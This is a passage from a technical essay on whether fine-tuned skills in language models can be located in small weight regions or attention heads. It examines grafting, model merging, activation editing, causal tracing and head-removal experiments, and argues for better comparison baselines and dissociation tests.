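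Panigrahi and colleagues present this as an advantage of grafting, and it is one for anyone who wants to use the model, but it also means the graft restores only part of what fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuned model gives most of its QNLI answers with high confidence, right or wrong, while the grafted model's confidence varies much more. So the region restores most of the correct answers, but much of the added confidence comes from the rest of the weight change. Scoring log-odds instead of accuracy would probably have shown a smaller share of the gain restored.

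### Accuracy on shifted data

A region might score well because it captures quirks of one dataset. Panigrahi and colleagues tested this by training on one dataset and measuring accuracy on another without further training. MPQA contains opinion phrases from news articles, while Yelp and SST-2 contain reviews. QNLI pairs questions with possible answers. MNLI and SNLI pair statements, and the model must judge whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. The table shows percent accuracy on the second dataset. The LoRA models were trained separately, with trainable weights equal to about 0.05% of the model.

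| Trained on → tested on | Full fine-tuning | Graft, 1% | Graft, 0.01% | LoRA, 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPQA → Yelp | 74.2 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 79.8 |
| MPQA → SST-2 | 77.6 | 81.7 | 84.6 | 64.7 |
| QNLI → MNLI | 65.7 | 70.6 | 71.8 | 57.2 |
| QNLI → SNLI | 62.1 | 74.8 | 80.1 | 57.9 |

The smallest graft did best in every row and beat full fine-tuning by 18 points in the last. Grafting brought little or no advantage when the second dataset was close to the first, as with film reviews and other reviews. Full fine-tuning on MPQA gave 77.6% on SST-2, almost exactly what the base model scored there with a random graft. If both evaluations used the same prompt, full fine-tuning on MPQA's news phrases added nothing on SST-2's film reviews, while grafting the small region from the same model added about seven points.

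This makes it unlikely that the region contains only quirks of the training set. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that grafting captures the "core" skill. They add that using few weights can't fully explain the result, since LoRA also trains few parameters but transfers worse. Retraining the region from scratch also lost part of the advantage, scoring 66.4% on SNLI instead of 80.1%.

But the benefit may come more from staying close to the base model than from the region's location. The researchers compared grafting with WiSE-FT, which moves every weight part of the way from its base value to its fine-tuned value, without selecting a region. For transfer from QNLI, the best balance they found with WiSE-FT was 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the shifted one, compared with 84.2% and 80.0% with grafting. WiSE-FT did better on another pair of datasets. Since scaling down the whole weight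 change can give similar transfer, good transfer after a graft is only weak evidence that the choice of region matters.

### Effects on other tasks

To test whether a region serves one skill or many, Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa-base model on eight datasets at once, then searched for a separate region for each task, starting from an empty mask. They grafted each region into the base model and measured the share of the gain it restored on all eight tasks. They calculated this share with the formula for $R$, using the multi-task model as the fine-tuned model.

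Each region mainly helped with its own task and a few related ones. The regions for SST-2 and CR, a set of customer reviews, helped with each other's tasks, as did those for SNLI and MNLI. The regions shared few weights, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more. If the regions had contained only a shared answer format, every region would have helped with every task.

A narrower version of that explanation remains possible. SST-2 and CR both use positive and negative labels, and SNLI and MNLI share a set of labels, so a region could transfer within each pair by making the right answer words more likely. The result for MRPC and QQP suggests that labels can't explain everything. Both tasks involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing, but the MRPC region helped with QQP and not the reverse. A region for QNLI, whose labels mean something else, also helped with QQP, perhaps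 because both tasks involve questions.

Combining regions worked fairly well. For five groups of tasks, the researchers grafted the union of the group's regions and recovered around 70% of the gains on those tasks and related ones, without similar gains on other tasks. Ten further gradient steps on the mask raised this to around 80%. The original search had not required the regions to work together, but they all came from one model, whose training had already made the underlying changes compatible.

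A last experiment in the paper used regions to prevent forgetting. The researchers trained a model on QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2. Ordinary fine-tuning in this order left QNLI accuracy at 67.5%, compared with 88.0% for a model trained on QNLI alone. When they instead trained only the weights in each new task's region that no earlier region contained, QNLI accuracy stayed at 86.5%, with 90.8% on AG News and 92.5% on SST-2.

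To test each task, the researchers reset the model to its base values and grafted the regions for that task and any earlier ones. QNLI came first, so it was tested with only its own region, and learning AG News and SST-2 could not have lowered its score. The result shows that small regions can store skills separately and that a new skill can work when older ones are present. It doesn't show whether an older skill still works when a newer one is present.

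### Grafting into a host that has other skills

The experimenter can also put the region into a host model that already has other skills, and then has to measure both how much of the new skill returns and how much the host's own skills change. If the region restores the skill in the base model but not in the host, then either it needed base weights that the host no longer has, or the host's other changes interfere with it. If the skill returns but the host's own skills get worse, the region alters something that those skills use.

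Neither outcome would show that the skill was somewhere else in the model it came from. A graft that leaves the host model undisturbed is also weak evidence unless the new skill works there, because grafting a random region of the same size would probably leave the host undisturbed too.

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, ran an experiment of this kind in order to merge several fine-tuned models into one without retraining. They search for each region by minimizing

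$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(S) \odot \Delta) + \lambda \sum_j \sigma(S_j)$$

and then round every $\sigma(S_j)$ to 0 or 1. The second term penalizes large regions, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues kept theirs small by stopping early. The resulting regions contain 1% of the weights, a hundred times the share in the 2023 experiments.

These regions averaged 80.4% on twelve language tasks when grafted one at a time into RoBERTa-base, compared with 81.1% for the fine-tuned models. He and colleagues also ran the earlier search method and got 80.1%, so a second group has reproduced the basic result on the same base model. The result also extends to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On eight image classification tasks, CLIP averaged 90.5% after fine-tuning, 89.5% with regions found by He and colleagues' method, and 87.1% with regions found by the earlier method.

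To merge the models, they add all the regions to the base model at once. Where several regions contain the same weight, they average the changes to it. Each skill then has to work alongside all the others. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the language tasks. The task in TREC is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, and the task in Subj is to judge whether a sentence is subjective.

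| Task | Fine-tuned model | Region alone in base model | All twelve regions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| QNLI | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.4 |
| TREC | 93.8 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| Subj | 93.1 | 93.3 | 82.0 |
| SNLI | 79.1 | 77.2 | 62.1 |
| MNLI | 70.6 | 70.3 | 58.0 |

The average fell from 80.4% to 75.9%, but the losses were uneven. SST-2 and the three other sentiment tasks lost at most 1.6 points. Their regions overlap more than most, and the changes to the shared weights are nearly parallel, so averaging them does little harm. SNLI and MNLI lost 15 and 12 points, even though their regions had helped each other in the multi-task experiment. This time, He and colleagues had fine-tuned a separate model for each task, so no training had made the changes compatible. On the eight image tasks, the average fell by almost ten points.

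Regions can interfere because two tasks need different values for the same weight, or because one region changes the residual stream that another region takes as input, even if the two share no weights. In the image experiment, the eight regions of 1% each covered about 7% of the model. At least three-quarters of the selected positions must therefore have belonged to only one task and kept their exact fine-tuned values, yet accuracy still fell considerably. To separate the two causes, one could give all the shared weights to a single task. If that task still performed worse than with its region alone, the other regions must be interfering through the activations.

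Small regions interfere much less than full weight changes. Averaging the twelve fully fine-tuned models gave 56.3%, and adding up their full weight changes with the best scaling found gave 67.5%. Much of what fine-tuning changed outside the regions was therefore unnecessary for its own task and harmful to others. The merged CLIP model also kept more of its original ability to classify images from the general ImageNet collection than models merged by other methods.

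Other merging methods use masks in a way that looks similar but supports a different conclusion. *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression* (2024) begins with the combined weight change of several tasks and makes a mask for each one. The mask keeps a weight if the task's own change there is large compared with what the other tasks add:

$$\gamma_j = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad |\Delta_j| \geq \lambda\,|\Delta^{\text{merged}}_j - \Delta_j|$$

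Applying one task's mask to the combined change restores performance to the level of the original fine-tuned model. The paper concludes that merging had not erased the task's information and that interference from other tasks had caused the loss. But these masks are large. He and colleagues found that the recommended settings keep at least a quarter of all weights, and that the merging method built on these masks scored below 48% on the language tasks when they reduced the masks to 1%. Because a mask can restore a skill by leaving out conflicting changes, its success is better evidence of where the other tasks interfere than of where the skill is.

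*Training-free Task Classification for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2026) describes EMR-Merging, which goes further from the original test. EMR-Merging combines all tasks into one shared weight change and gives each task a mask and a scaling factor, so the inserted values are not the ones that fine-tuning on the task produced. This may be a good way to store many models in little space, but its success wouldn't show where a skill is located in any of the original models.

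### Missing tests and larger models

Panigrahi and colleagues report no removal test, so $L(\gamma)$ is unknown for their regions. They also fixed the fine-tuning seed. After single-task training with AdamW, a different optimizer, small grafts failed unless training penalized changes to the weights.

The Fisher comparison suggests that a removal test on SST-2 might find most of the learned region unnecessary for classifying film reviews, even though the complete region is sufficient. The Fisher region restored about 90% of the gain on that task, and if the two regions are the same size, it contains only around 17% of the learned region's weights. Reverting the other 83% would leave the whole Fisher region in place, so if adding changes never hurts, the model should lose at most about a tenth of the gain. On the other three tasks, the Fisher region restored too little of the gain to support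 a similar prediction.

The models were also small. Besides RoBERTa-base, Panigrahi and colleagues tested the smallest version of GPT-2, which predicts the next token as current language models do. It needed regions five times as large, at 0.05% of the weights. Accuracy on SST-2 was 88.8% after the graft and 90.6% after full fine-tuning, but three of the sentence-pair tasks fell just below the 95% mark. All the tasks involved choosing among a few labels, so the experiments don't show whether grafting can transfer the ability to write longer answers.

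He and colleagues tried grafting on GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, using regions that contained 1% of them. They had trouble finding a skill to graft, because most of the dozens of public fine-tuned versions they tested were not noticeably better than the base model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the graft scored 26.4% and the fine-tuned model 27.3%, which they report as recovering 97% of performance. But the questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Measured from that baseline, the graft restored about 61% of the gain, and one point of noise in its score would move that share by more than 40 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the graft scored 43.6% and the fine-tuned model 48.8%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the graft matched the fine-tuned model. The search for the regions used substitute datasets to avoid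 training on the test questions, which may account for some of the shortfall.

*Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the 2023 method as a baseline on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained first on code and then on mathematics. With a limit of 10% of the weights (803 million), a thousand times the original share, the method raised the average over seven benchmarks from 59.0% to 61.3%. The paper's own method reached 64.3% with the same limit, but it relies largely on low-rank compression, which doesn't confine the change to a region.

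The comparison includes no score for the fully fine-tuned model, so the exact share of the gain that the graft restored is unknown. If the fully fine-tuned model scored at least 64.3%, the graft restored less than half of the gain, despite its much larger budget. The result therefore doesn't come close to repeating the 2023 finding at this scale. Sun and colleagues' weight patching doesn't provide the missing evidence either, because it scores activations instead of answers.

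## Whether other places would do as well

When a graft or an edit works, it is tempting to conclude that the skill is wherever the experimenter intervened. The argument has two premises:

1. An intervention at place A gives the model the skill.
2. An intervention at A could do this only if the skill is at A.

An experiment can support the first premise directly. The second implies that the same kind of intervention would fail wherever the skill is absent, so it concerns all the places where the experimenter did not intervene. Wang and Veitch find this pattern of reasoning in many interpretability papers. Researchers use a heuristic to pick a candidate location and edit the model's activations there. If the behavior changes as expected, they count that as evidence that the location is responsible.

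The argument can still have some force if only most other places would fail. Suppose that interventions succeed at a share $q$ of the places that don't hold the skill. By Bayes' rule, a success at A multiplies the odds that the skill is at A by

$$\frac{P(\text{success at A} \mid \text{skill at A})}{P(\text{success at A} \mid \text{skill elsewhere})} \leq \frac{1}{q}$$

If $q$ is 1%, a success raises the odds at most a hundredfold. If every place works, $q$ is 100% and a success is no evidence. Experimenters can estimate $q$ only by intervening at other places.

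### Optimized edits at random attention heads

Wang and Veitch made such an estimate for inference-time intervention (ITI), a method that makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. For every head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's activations whether an answer was true or false. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers as the candidate location. The vector added at each head was the scaled difference between its average activations on true and false answers. Language models judged the edited model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score was the product of the two averages.

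Wang and Veitch first compared the 16 selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads, making the same kind of edit to each set. The selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and edits at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. Taken alone, this is a strong result from a sensible comparison.

But the comparison had a weakness. The same activations determined both which heads to edit and which vectors to add. If a head's activations hardly separate true answers from false ones, the difference between their averages is mostly noise, so the edit may fail because the vector is bad. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best edit available at each location. They trained on 6,560 pairs of answers with a loss called IPO, which raises the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one, up to a threshold. For a set $S$ of heads in one layer, the edit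 changes the residual stream to

$$x^{\text{edited}} = x^{\text{orig}} + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $o$ lists the outputs of all heads in the layer, and $W_h$ is the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the residual stream. Training sets $a$ and the vectors $b_h$. The sum gives the direction of the edit, and the product $\langle a, o \rangle$ gives its strength for the current text. The edit is a rank-1 LoRA change confined to the chosen heads.

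Optimized edits to the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the same kind of change at every head. Optimized edits to the random sets often worked just as well, although these same sets had done poorly before. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five matched the result of training at all heads, and none of the five had a very accurate classifier.

Five successes in 24 give an estimate of about 21% for $q$, so success at a head can multiply the odds that it holds truthfulness by at most 4.8. If exactly one of the 1,024 heads held truthfulness, and all were equally likely to be that head, a success would raise a head's probability from 0.1% to about 0.5%. With a sample of only 24, $q$ is very uncertain, but even if it were 7%, the maximum factor would be about 14.

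The edit at a single head is not fully local, because it adds its vector through one head but sets its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. A random head might therefore succeed partly because the edit takes information from another head, possibly one of the 16 that ITI selected. Wang and Veitch mention that one could use a constant strength instead, which would remove this possibility, but they chose the more flexible form to get closer to the best possible edit. Their experiment shows that many heads can deliver truthful behavior, but not that the information controlling the edit is equally available everywhere.

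The selected heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might have a special connection to what the model "knows" as opposed to what it writes, though they don't consider the result rigorous evidence. Even if the connection is real, someone monitoring only those heads could miss a change in truthfulness caused by other parts of the model.

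This result covers one behavior in one model, and the baseline for "training at all heads" is a low-rank change to the attention output matrices, so training every weight might have done better. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't by itself establish where a behavior is located.

### Whether tracing a fact predicts where to edit it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a similar problem with single facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly a standard localization method pointed to each layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact with a false one.

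The localization method is causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original feed-forward outputs at one token, in a few neighbouring layers, while leaving the noise in place. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

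$$T = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring some layers brought "Seattle" back to 0.47, for example, $T$ would be about 0.5.

Hase and colleagues edited mainly with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to the second matrix of one feed-forward block. ROME's developers had chosen to edit layer 6 of GPT-J based on average tracing results. Hase and colleagues measured an edit's success as the rise in the false answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise.

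Edits at layer 6 did not work better for facts with a large tracing effect there, as they should have if the tracing effect showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

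ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation among the earlier layers for tracing to explain. The last layer's poor result probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning confined to one or five layers. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

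They also tested whether tracing might predict a different kind of edit. Inserting a false answer is quite different from restoring a true one, so they tried erasing the fact, strengthening it, and replacing it with the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy. Tracing was hardly more useful for any of these. It helped most when they trained the model to give the true answer despite the noise, which closely imitates tracing, but it still added only about 3 points.

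The uniformly high success rates matter more for the missing premise than the correlations do. If ROME can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is very little evidence of where the fact was. Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." In their view, causal tracing tests which activations carry the information and edit success tests something else, so neither can validate the other. They therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong.

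Later work has found closer agreement in some models, though mostly by comparing averages. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They moved an editing window of four layers through each model and ranked the positions by edit success and by average tracing effect. The two rankings were almost identical in LLaDA (ρ = 0.98) but agreed much less in Dream (ρ = 0.33), where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers with larger average tracing effects also gave better edits in models that take speech as input.

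These findings are compatible with the earlier one because early and middle layers may be better on average for both tracing and editing, even if tracing an individual fact gives no further information about where to edit it. Park and Jo choose the layers by measuring edit success directly.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirm in three models with seven to nine billion weights that choosing components by their effect on the output often works no better than training the whole model. They argue that this kind of selection favours components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look the fact up. To find the lookup layers for athletes and their sports, they trained classifiers on each layer's activations and chose the layers where the sport quickly became easier to predict.

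Edits confined to the lookup layers held up better when Guo and colleagues asked about the facts in a multiple-choice format, and when they restored half of the original facts through further training and tested the other half. So places that seem interchangeable on the original prompt may differ on a harder test, and the value of $q$ depends on what counts as success.

Whether it helps to confine training to a located region can also depend on the model. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of training language-model agents on human corrections, training only the layers picked out by causal tests beat the default method in all three runs on a Qwen model but failed in other model families.

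### Creating a skill and finding one

A defender of localization can object that all these edits add something new to the model. Wang and Veitch trained a head on thousands of examples, which could have given it a role it never had before. A random head's success shows that editing that head can make the model more truthful, but the unedited model may still rely on the 16 selected heads. This objection limits what the failed comparison can prove. It doesn't support the original argument, though, because the success at the 16 selected heads could also have come from training.

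*The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) shows that many different sets of weights can acquire a skill. The researchers used reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers to train Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on mathematics and on sorting names, changing only a random 1% of the weights. Nearly all of the 20 random selections matched or exceeded full training, even though any two shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. Smaller selections worked down to about 0.05% of the weights, but performance fell sharply at 0.01%, or about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. The learning rates were at least a hundred times the rate for full training, and training collapsed more often. Like the BitFit result, this shows only where a skill can be learned.

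Grafting avoids much of this difficulty because it only copies values that fine-tuning has already produced. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, grafting random regions of 8,500 weights restored almost none of the gain, which suggests that not just any set of that size can carry the skill in this sense. Wang and Veitch's result therefore counts more against claims based on edits than against claims based on grafts.

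But this comparison has a weakness similar to the one Wang and Veitch found in the ITI comparison. Panigrahi and colleagues optimized the learned region on labeled examples of the task, but not the random ones, so the learned region might have done better partly because the search itself introduced the skill.

### Whether a mask search can train a model

At first sight, a search that only chooses which changes to copy seems to have little room to teach anything, especially when it keeps just one weight in ten thousand. Counting the possible choices shows that it has plenty. The number of bits needed to specify $k$ weights out of $N$ is approximately

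$$\log_2 \binom{N}{k} \approx k \log_2 \frac{eN}{k}$$

Specifying which 8,500 weights were chosen out of 85 million takes 8,500 × 14.73, or about 125,000 bits. A two-class task with 4,096 examples per class has 8,192 labels, and each holds at most one bit. In principle, the choice of weights could record every label about 15 times over.

This is an upper limit on capacity. The actual search used much less of it, because it stayed close to its starting mask and could reach only a tiny part of the possible masks. Memorizing the training labels also wouldn't explain high accuracy on new examples. But full fine-tuning had learned, from the same number of labels, a skill that generalizes. The search might have done so too, and the small size of the region doesn't rule this out.

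A rough calculation shows how selecting weights can amount to training. Let $g_j$ be the slope of the loss with respect to weight $j$ in the base model. For small changes, grafting a mask $\gamma$ alters the loss by about

$$\sum_j \gamma_j \, g_j \, \Delta_j$$

If $\Delta$ were random noise containing no skill, the products $g_j \Delta_j$ would be positive about as often as negative. A search could still lower the loss by picking the weights with the most negative products, where the noise happens to point in a useful direction. Because the slopes come from task data, moving along them is a form of learning, and the improvement can carry over to new examples.

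If the products followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the most negative 8,500 of 85 million would average about −4$s$, and their sum would be about −34,000$s$. The sum for a random region of the same size would typically lie within about 92$s$ of zero. The selected region would therefore have an effect several hundred times larger, even though the weight change was pure noise. This makes comparison with random regions a weak test for a learned region.

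The calculation ignores how the changes interact, and real weight changes may not follow a normal distribution. It also doesn't show that noise could supply enough of the right changes to reach high accuracy, since the search can't enlarge any individual change. Experiments with better comparisons are needed to determine whether real searches mostly find a skill or mostly train one.

### Choosing comparison regions

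The comparisons below test different ways in which a successful graft could be misleading. They use film reviews as the example task.

| Comparison | Procedure | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Random region | Graft the same number of weights, chosen at random | Almost any part of the weight change is enough |
| Search elsewhere | Repeat the search with the first region's weights excluded | Another region can also supply the skill |
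| Shuffled weight change | Move the entries of $\Delta$ to random positions, then repeat the search | The search can build the skill without what fine-tuning learned |
| Region for another task | Graft the film-review changes at positions chosen for news topics | The positions are useful for many tasks |

A random region should resemble the learned one in more than size. If most of the learned region lies in the later feed-forward blocks, where fine-tuning has made large changes, weights drawn evenly from the whole model would differ from it in depth, component type and size of change. Any of these could explain a difference in score. A fairer comparison takes the same number of weights from each matrix and matches the sizes of their changes. Guo and colleagues similarly gave their selected and random sets the same number of weights. They also tested random feed-forward layers to check whether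 confining training to any such layers made edits more robust.

One random region is also too few. If the learned region beats all $n$ random ones, a test based only on their ranking can't give a p-value below $1/(n+1)$, so reaching 5% takes at least 19 random regions. Wang and Veitch used 16 sets of random heads, so the lowest p-value they could get from such a test is 1/17. The much smaller p-value they report must depend on assumptions about the distribution of scores, or on treating repeated measurements of the same set as separate observations. Their later experiment also illustrates that statistical significance can't make up for a poor comparison.

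Searching elsewhere for a second region is the most direct test of the missing premise. The search runs the same optimization, with the same data and budget, on the rest of the weight change. If it finds a region that works as well, and if adding weight changes never hurts performance, then neither region is necessary. Excluding only the first region's individual weights may be too lenient, because the second search could choose other weights in the same neurons. A stricter version excludes every neuron and attention head that contains any of the first region's weights, but 8,500 scattered weights might be spread across so many that little of the model is left to search.

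Shuffling the entries of $\Delta$ helps distinguish whether the search finds a skill already present in the changes or trains one itself. The experimenter rearranges the entries within each matrix, which preserves the sizes of the changes but destroys their relation to particular weights. The same search is then run with the same labels and number of steps, but with the starting mask recomputed for the shuffled changes. A more demanding version leaves each change at its own weight and randomly reverses its sign, so each weight still moves as far as it did in fine-tuning. If the search still does well, it may need only the information about which weights fine-tuning moved most, not the directions in which they moved.

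To test whether a region is specific to film reviews, an experimenter can find a mask with news-topic data and fill it with weight changes from the model trained on film reviews. If this graft classifies reviews well, the positions may belong to components that many tasks use. To test whether the search itself creates the skill, the experimenter can look for a film-review region in the weight changes of a model trained only on news topics. If the search restores the whole film-review gain, it probably created some of the skill, although learning the general answer format on news could also have helped.

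Suppose the learned region restores 91% of the gain, a matched random region restores 2%, a region found by searching the shuffled weight change restores 15%, and a region found by searching elsewhere in the model restores 88%. The low score after shuffling would be good evidence that fine-tuning put something in the learned region. But the search elsewhere would have found nearly as much of the skill in a separate part of the model, so it would be wrong to call the first region the skill's location.

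## Removing the skill and checking for side effects

If a skill gets much worse after a region's weights are reverted, that is weak evidence by itself that the skill is localized there. Reverting all the weight changes from fine-tuning always removes the entire gain, and enough damage anywhere in a model will ruin almost any skill. A removal test therefore also has to measure side effects and compare the region with others of equal size.

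### How to run a removal test

With film reviews as the target skill, a full test has five steps:

1. Score the base model and the fine-tuned model on film reviews, on several other tasks and on ordinary text.
2. Revert the region, score film reviews again and compute the share of gain lost, $L$.
3. Score the reverted model on the other tasks and check that it still writes fluently.
4. Do the same with comparison regions of equal size.
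5. Repeat the test with smaller and larger regions.

The base model's scores on the other tasks matter because fine-tuning may have made the model worse at them. Suppose the base model answers 62% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the fine-tuned model 58%. If reverting the region raises the score to 61%, fine-tuning's changes to that region caused most of the forgetting, and the change in score isn't a sign of damage. If the score instead falls to 50%, the reverted model is worse than both of the models it combines, which suggests that the old and new weights don't work together.

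One measure of fluency is the average log probability that the model assigns to each token of ordinary text. Reading some of the answers is also useful, because a model that keeps repeating one sentence will fail a film-review test for a reason unrelated to film reviews.

Removing a skill from a model fine-tuned only on film reviews is a weak test of side effects. All of the model's weight changes come from training on reviews, so reverting some of them mostly brings back the base model, which could already do the other tasks. The test is harder to pass if the same fine-tuning also taught the other skills, because reverting weights can then undo the changes those skills depend on. Panigrahi and colleagues trained a model on eight datasets at once that would have suited this harder test, but they used it only for grafts.

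Testing several skills also takes more comparison regions. With $n$ random regions, correcting for tests on $m$ skills can raise the lowest possible p-value of a rank test from $1/(n+1)$ to $m/(n+1)$. *When Skills Fail to Compose* originally planned to use 100 random sets of attention heads in a removal test on nine trained skills. The lowest possible corrected p-value would have been 9/101, or 0.089, so no result could have reached the usual 0.05. The paper raised the number of sets to 400 before running the test.

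Varying the region's size helps distinguish several possibilities. If a small region holds the skill, $L$ should rise steeply at small sizes, and random regions should reach a similar $L$ only when they cover much of the weight change. If $L$ stays near zero and then jumps as the region grows, parts of the region can probably compensate for each other, like the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel. If $L$ rises no faster than it does for random regions, the skill is spread out, or the search picked the wrong weights.

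### Why one dissociation is not enough

Suppose reverting region A lowers accuracy from 90% to 55% on film reviews but only from 91% to 89% on news topics. This result, called a single dissociation, could mean that A serves film reviews in particular, or that film reviews are easier to disrupt than news topics.

This effect can be large in mathematics. If a removal lowers the model's chance of getting each reasoning step right from 97% to 87%, accuracy falls by 10 points on questions that need one step. On math problems that need eight correct steps, it falls from 78% ($0.97^8$) to 33% ($0.87^8$). Someone comparing the two tests could wrongly conclude that the removed part specializes in mathematics, even though the removal damaged every step equally.

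In a double dissociation, removing region A harms skill 1 and spares skill 2, while removing region B harms skill 2 and spares skill 1. A difference in difficulty between the skills can't produce this pattern by itself. Suppose a single number $d$ measures the damage a removal does, and both skills get worse as $d$ grows, perhaps at very different rates. If skill 1 suffers more from removing A than from removing B, then $d_A > d_B$. If skill 2 suffers more from removing B, then $d_B > d_A$. These inequalities contradict each other, so the two removals must do different kinds of damage, not just different amounts.

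The argument relies only on this crossover, so it doesn't rule out that each region contributes to both skills. It also doesn't show that the two tests measure what their names suggest.

### Removing attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, ran removal tests on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They tested abilities the models already had, mostly from pretraining, rather than a skill added by a known round of fine-tuning. They removed an attention head by setting its output to zero.

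Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and a search that removes them one at a time to build up a set of five takes 5,120 evaluations. Bair and colleagues instead removed random groups of heads and worked out the effect of each head from the results. Their calculation assumes that

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if run $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$. There are more heads than runs, so many different values of $x$ would fit. The researchers added a penalty on the total size of the effects, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves a few important heads. This method, borrowed from a field called compressed sensing, took only 100 to 400 evaluations.

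The search adds up the separate effects of heads, so it is likely to miss heads that can substitute for each other. To find the mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers used 100 runs that each removed 2% of the heads. Any given pair of heads would be removed together in only about 0.04% of runs. If either head were enough on its own, the search would almost certainly never record the loss from removing both.

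It still found heads with large effects. Removing five of them from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by an average of 40.6 points from 78.5%. The average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. In one set of five, removing the top head alone lowered the score by 28.1 points, removing the top two by 30.7 and removing all five by 48.4. Replacing each head's output with its mean instead of zero gave a similar average loss of 36.3 points.

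The heads are probably needed for mathematics itself. GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, while the general benchmarks all compare the probabilities of given answers, so a drop on GSM8K alone could mean that the heads are needed for writing long answers. But removing them also lowered accuracy by 60.2 points on a simple arithmetic benchmark that compares given answers. The heads that Bair and colleagues associate with programming might still be needed for writing long answers rather than for programming, because both programming benchmarks require the model to write code.

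Other heads were necessary for almost every task. Removing head 29 in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B cut the average over 13 benchmarks from 70.3% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell to 1.2% on GSM8K, to zero on simple arithmetic and both programming benchmarks, and to roughly the level of guessing on MMLU. The model often repeated one sentence in its mathematics solutions, and it answered every problem in one programming benchmark with the same function for testing prime numbers.

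By the share of accuracy lost, this head looks more important for mathematics than the five mathematics heads together. But it isn't specific to mathematics, since removing it also hurt performance on every other test except swearing and rhyming. Those exceptions may be weak evidence about the head, because the swearing test only counts profane words in answers to 12 prompts, and a model could score well on it with repetitive text. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and exclude them from the sets for particular skills. Excluding them is reasonable, but it partly explains why the remaining heads have small side effects.

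Their detailed tables show how each set of heads affects its own skill and the general benchmarks, but not the other three skills, so they can't show a double dissociation between mathematics and programming, for example. But combining the separate results for two heads in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B reveals a double dissociation. The table gives accuracy in percent. WMDP biology tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, and MBPP is a programming benchmark.

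| Head removed | MMLU | WMDP biology | HellaSwag | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 64.5 | 70.5 | 46.2 |
| Head 14 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 69.0 | 45.4 |
| Head 23 | 60.1 | 63.9 | 32.9 | 11.4 |

These differences are too large to be noise, and task difficulty alone can't explain them. Removing head 14 had no effect on ARC, which also asks multiple-choice questions about science, so the head probably doesn't supply factual knowledge. Bair and colleagues suggest that smaller models have heads for a format rather than a subject. Evaluation software usually scores MMLU and WMDP by the letter the model chooses, and ARC and HellaSwag by the text of the answer. The double dissociation may therefore reflect the difference between choosing a letter and continuing a text.

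### Checking that the layers matter

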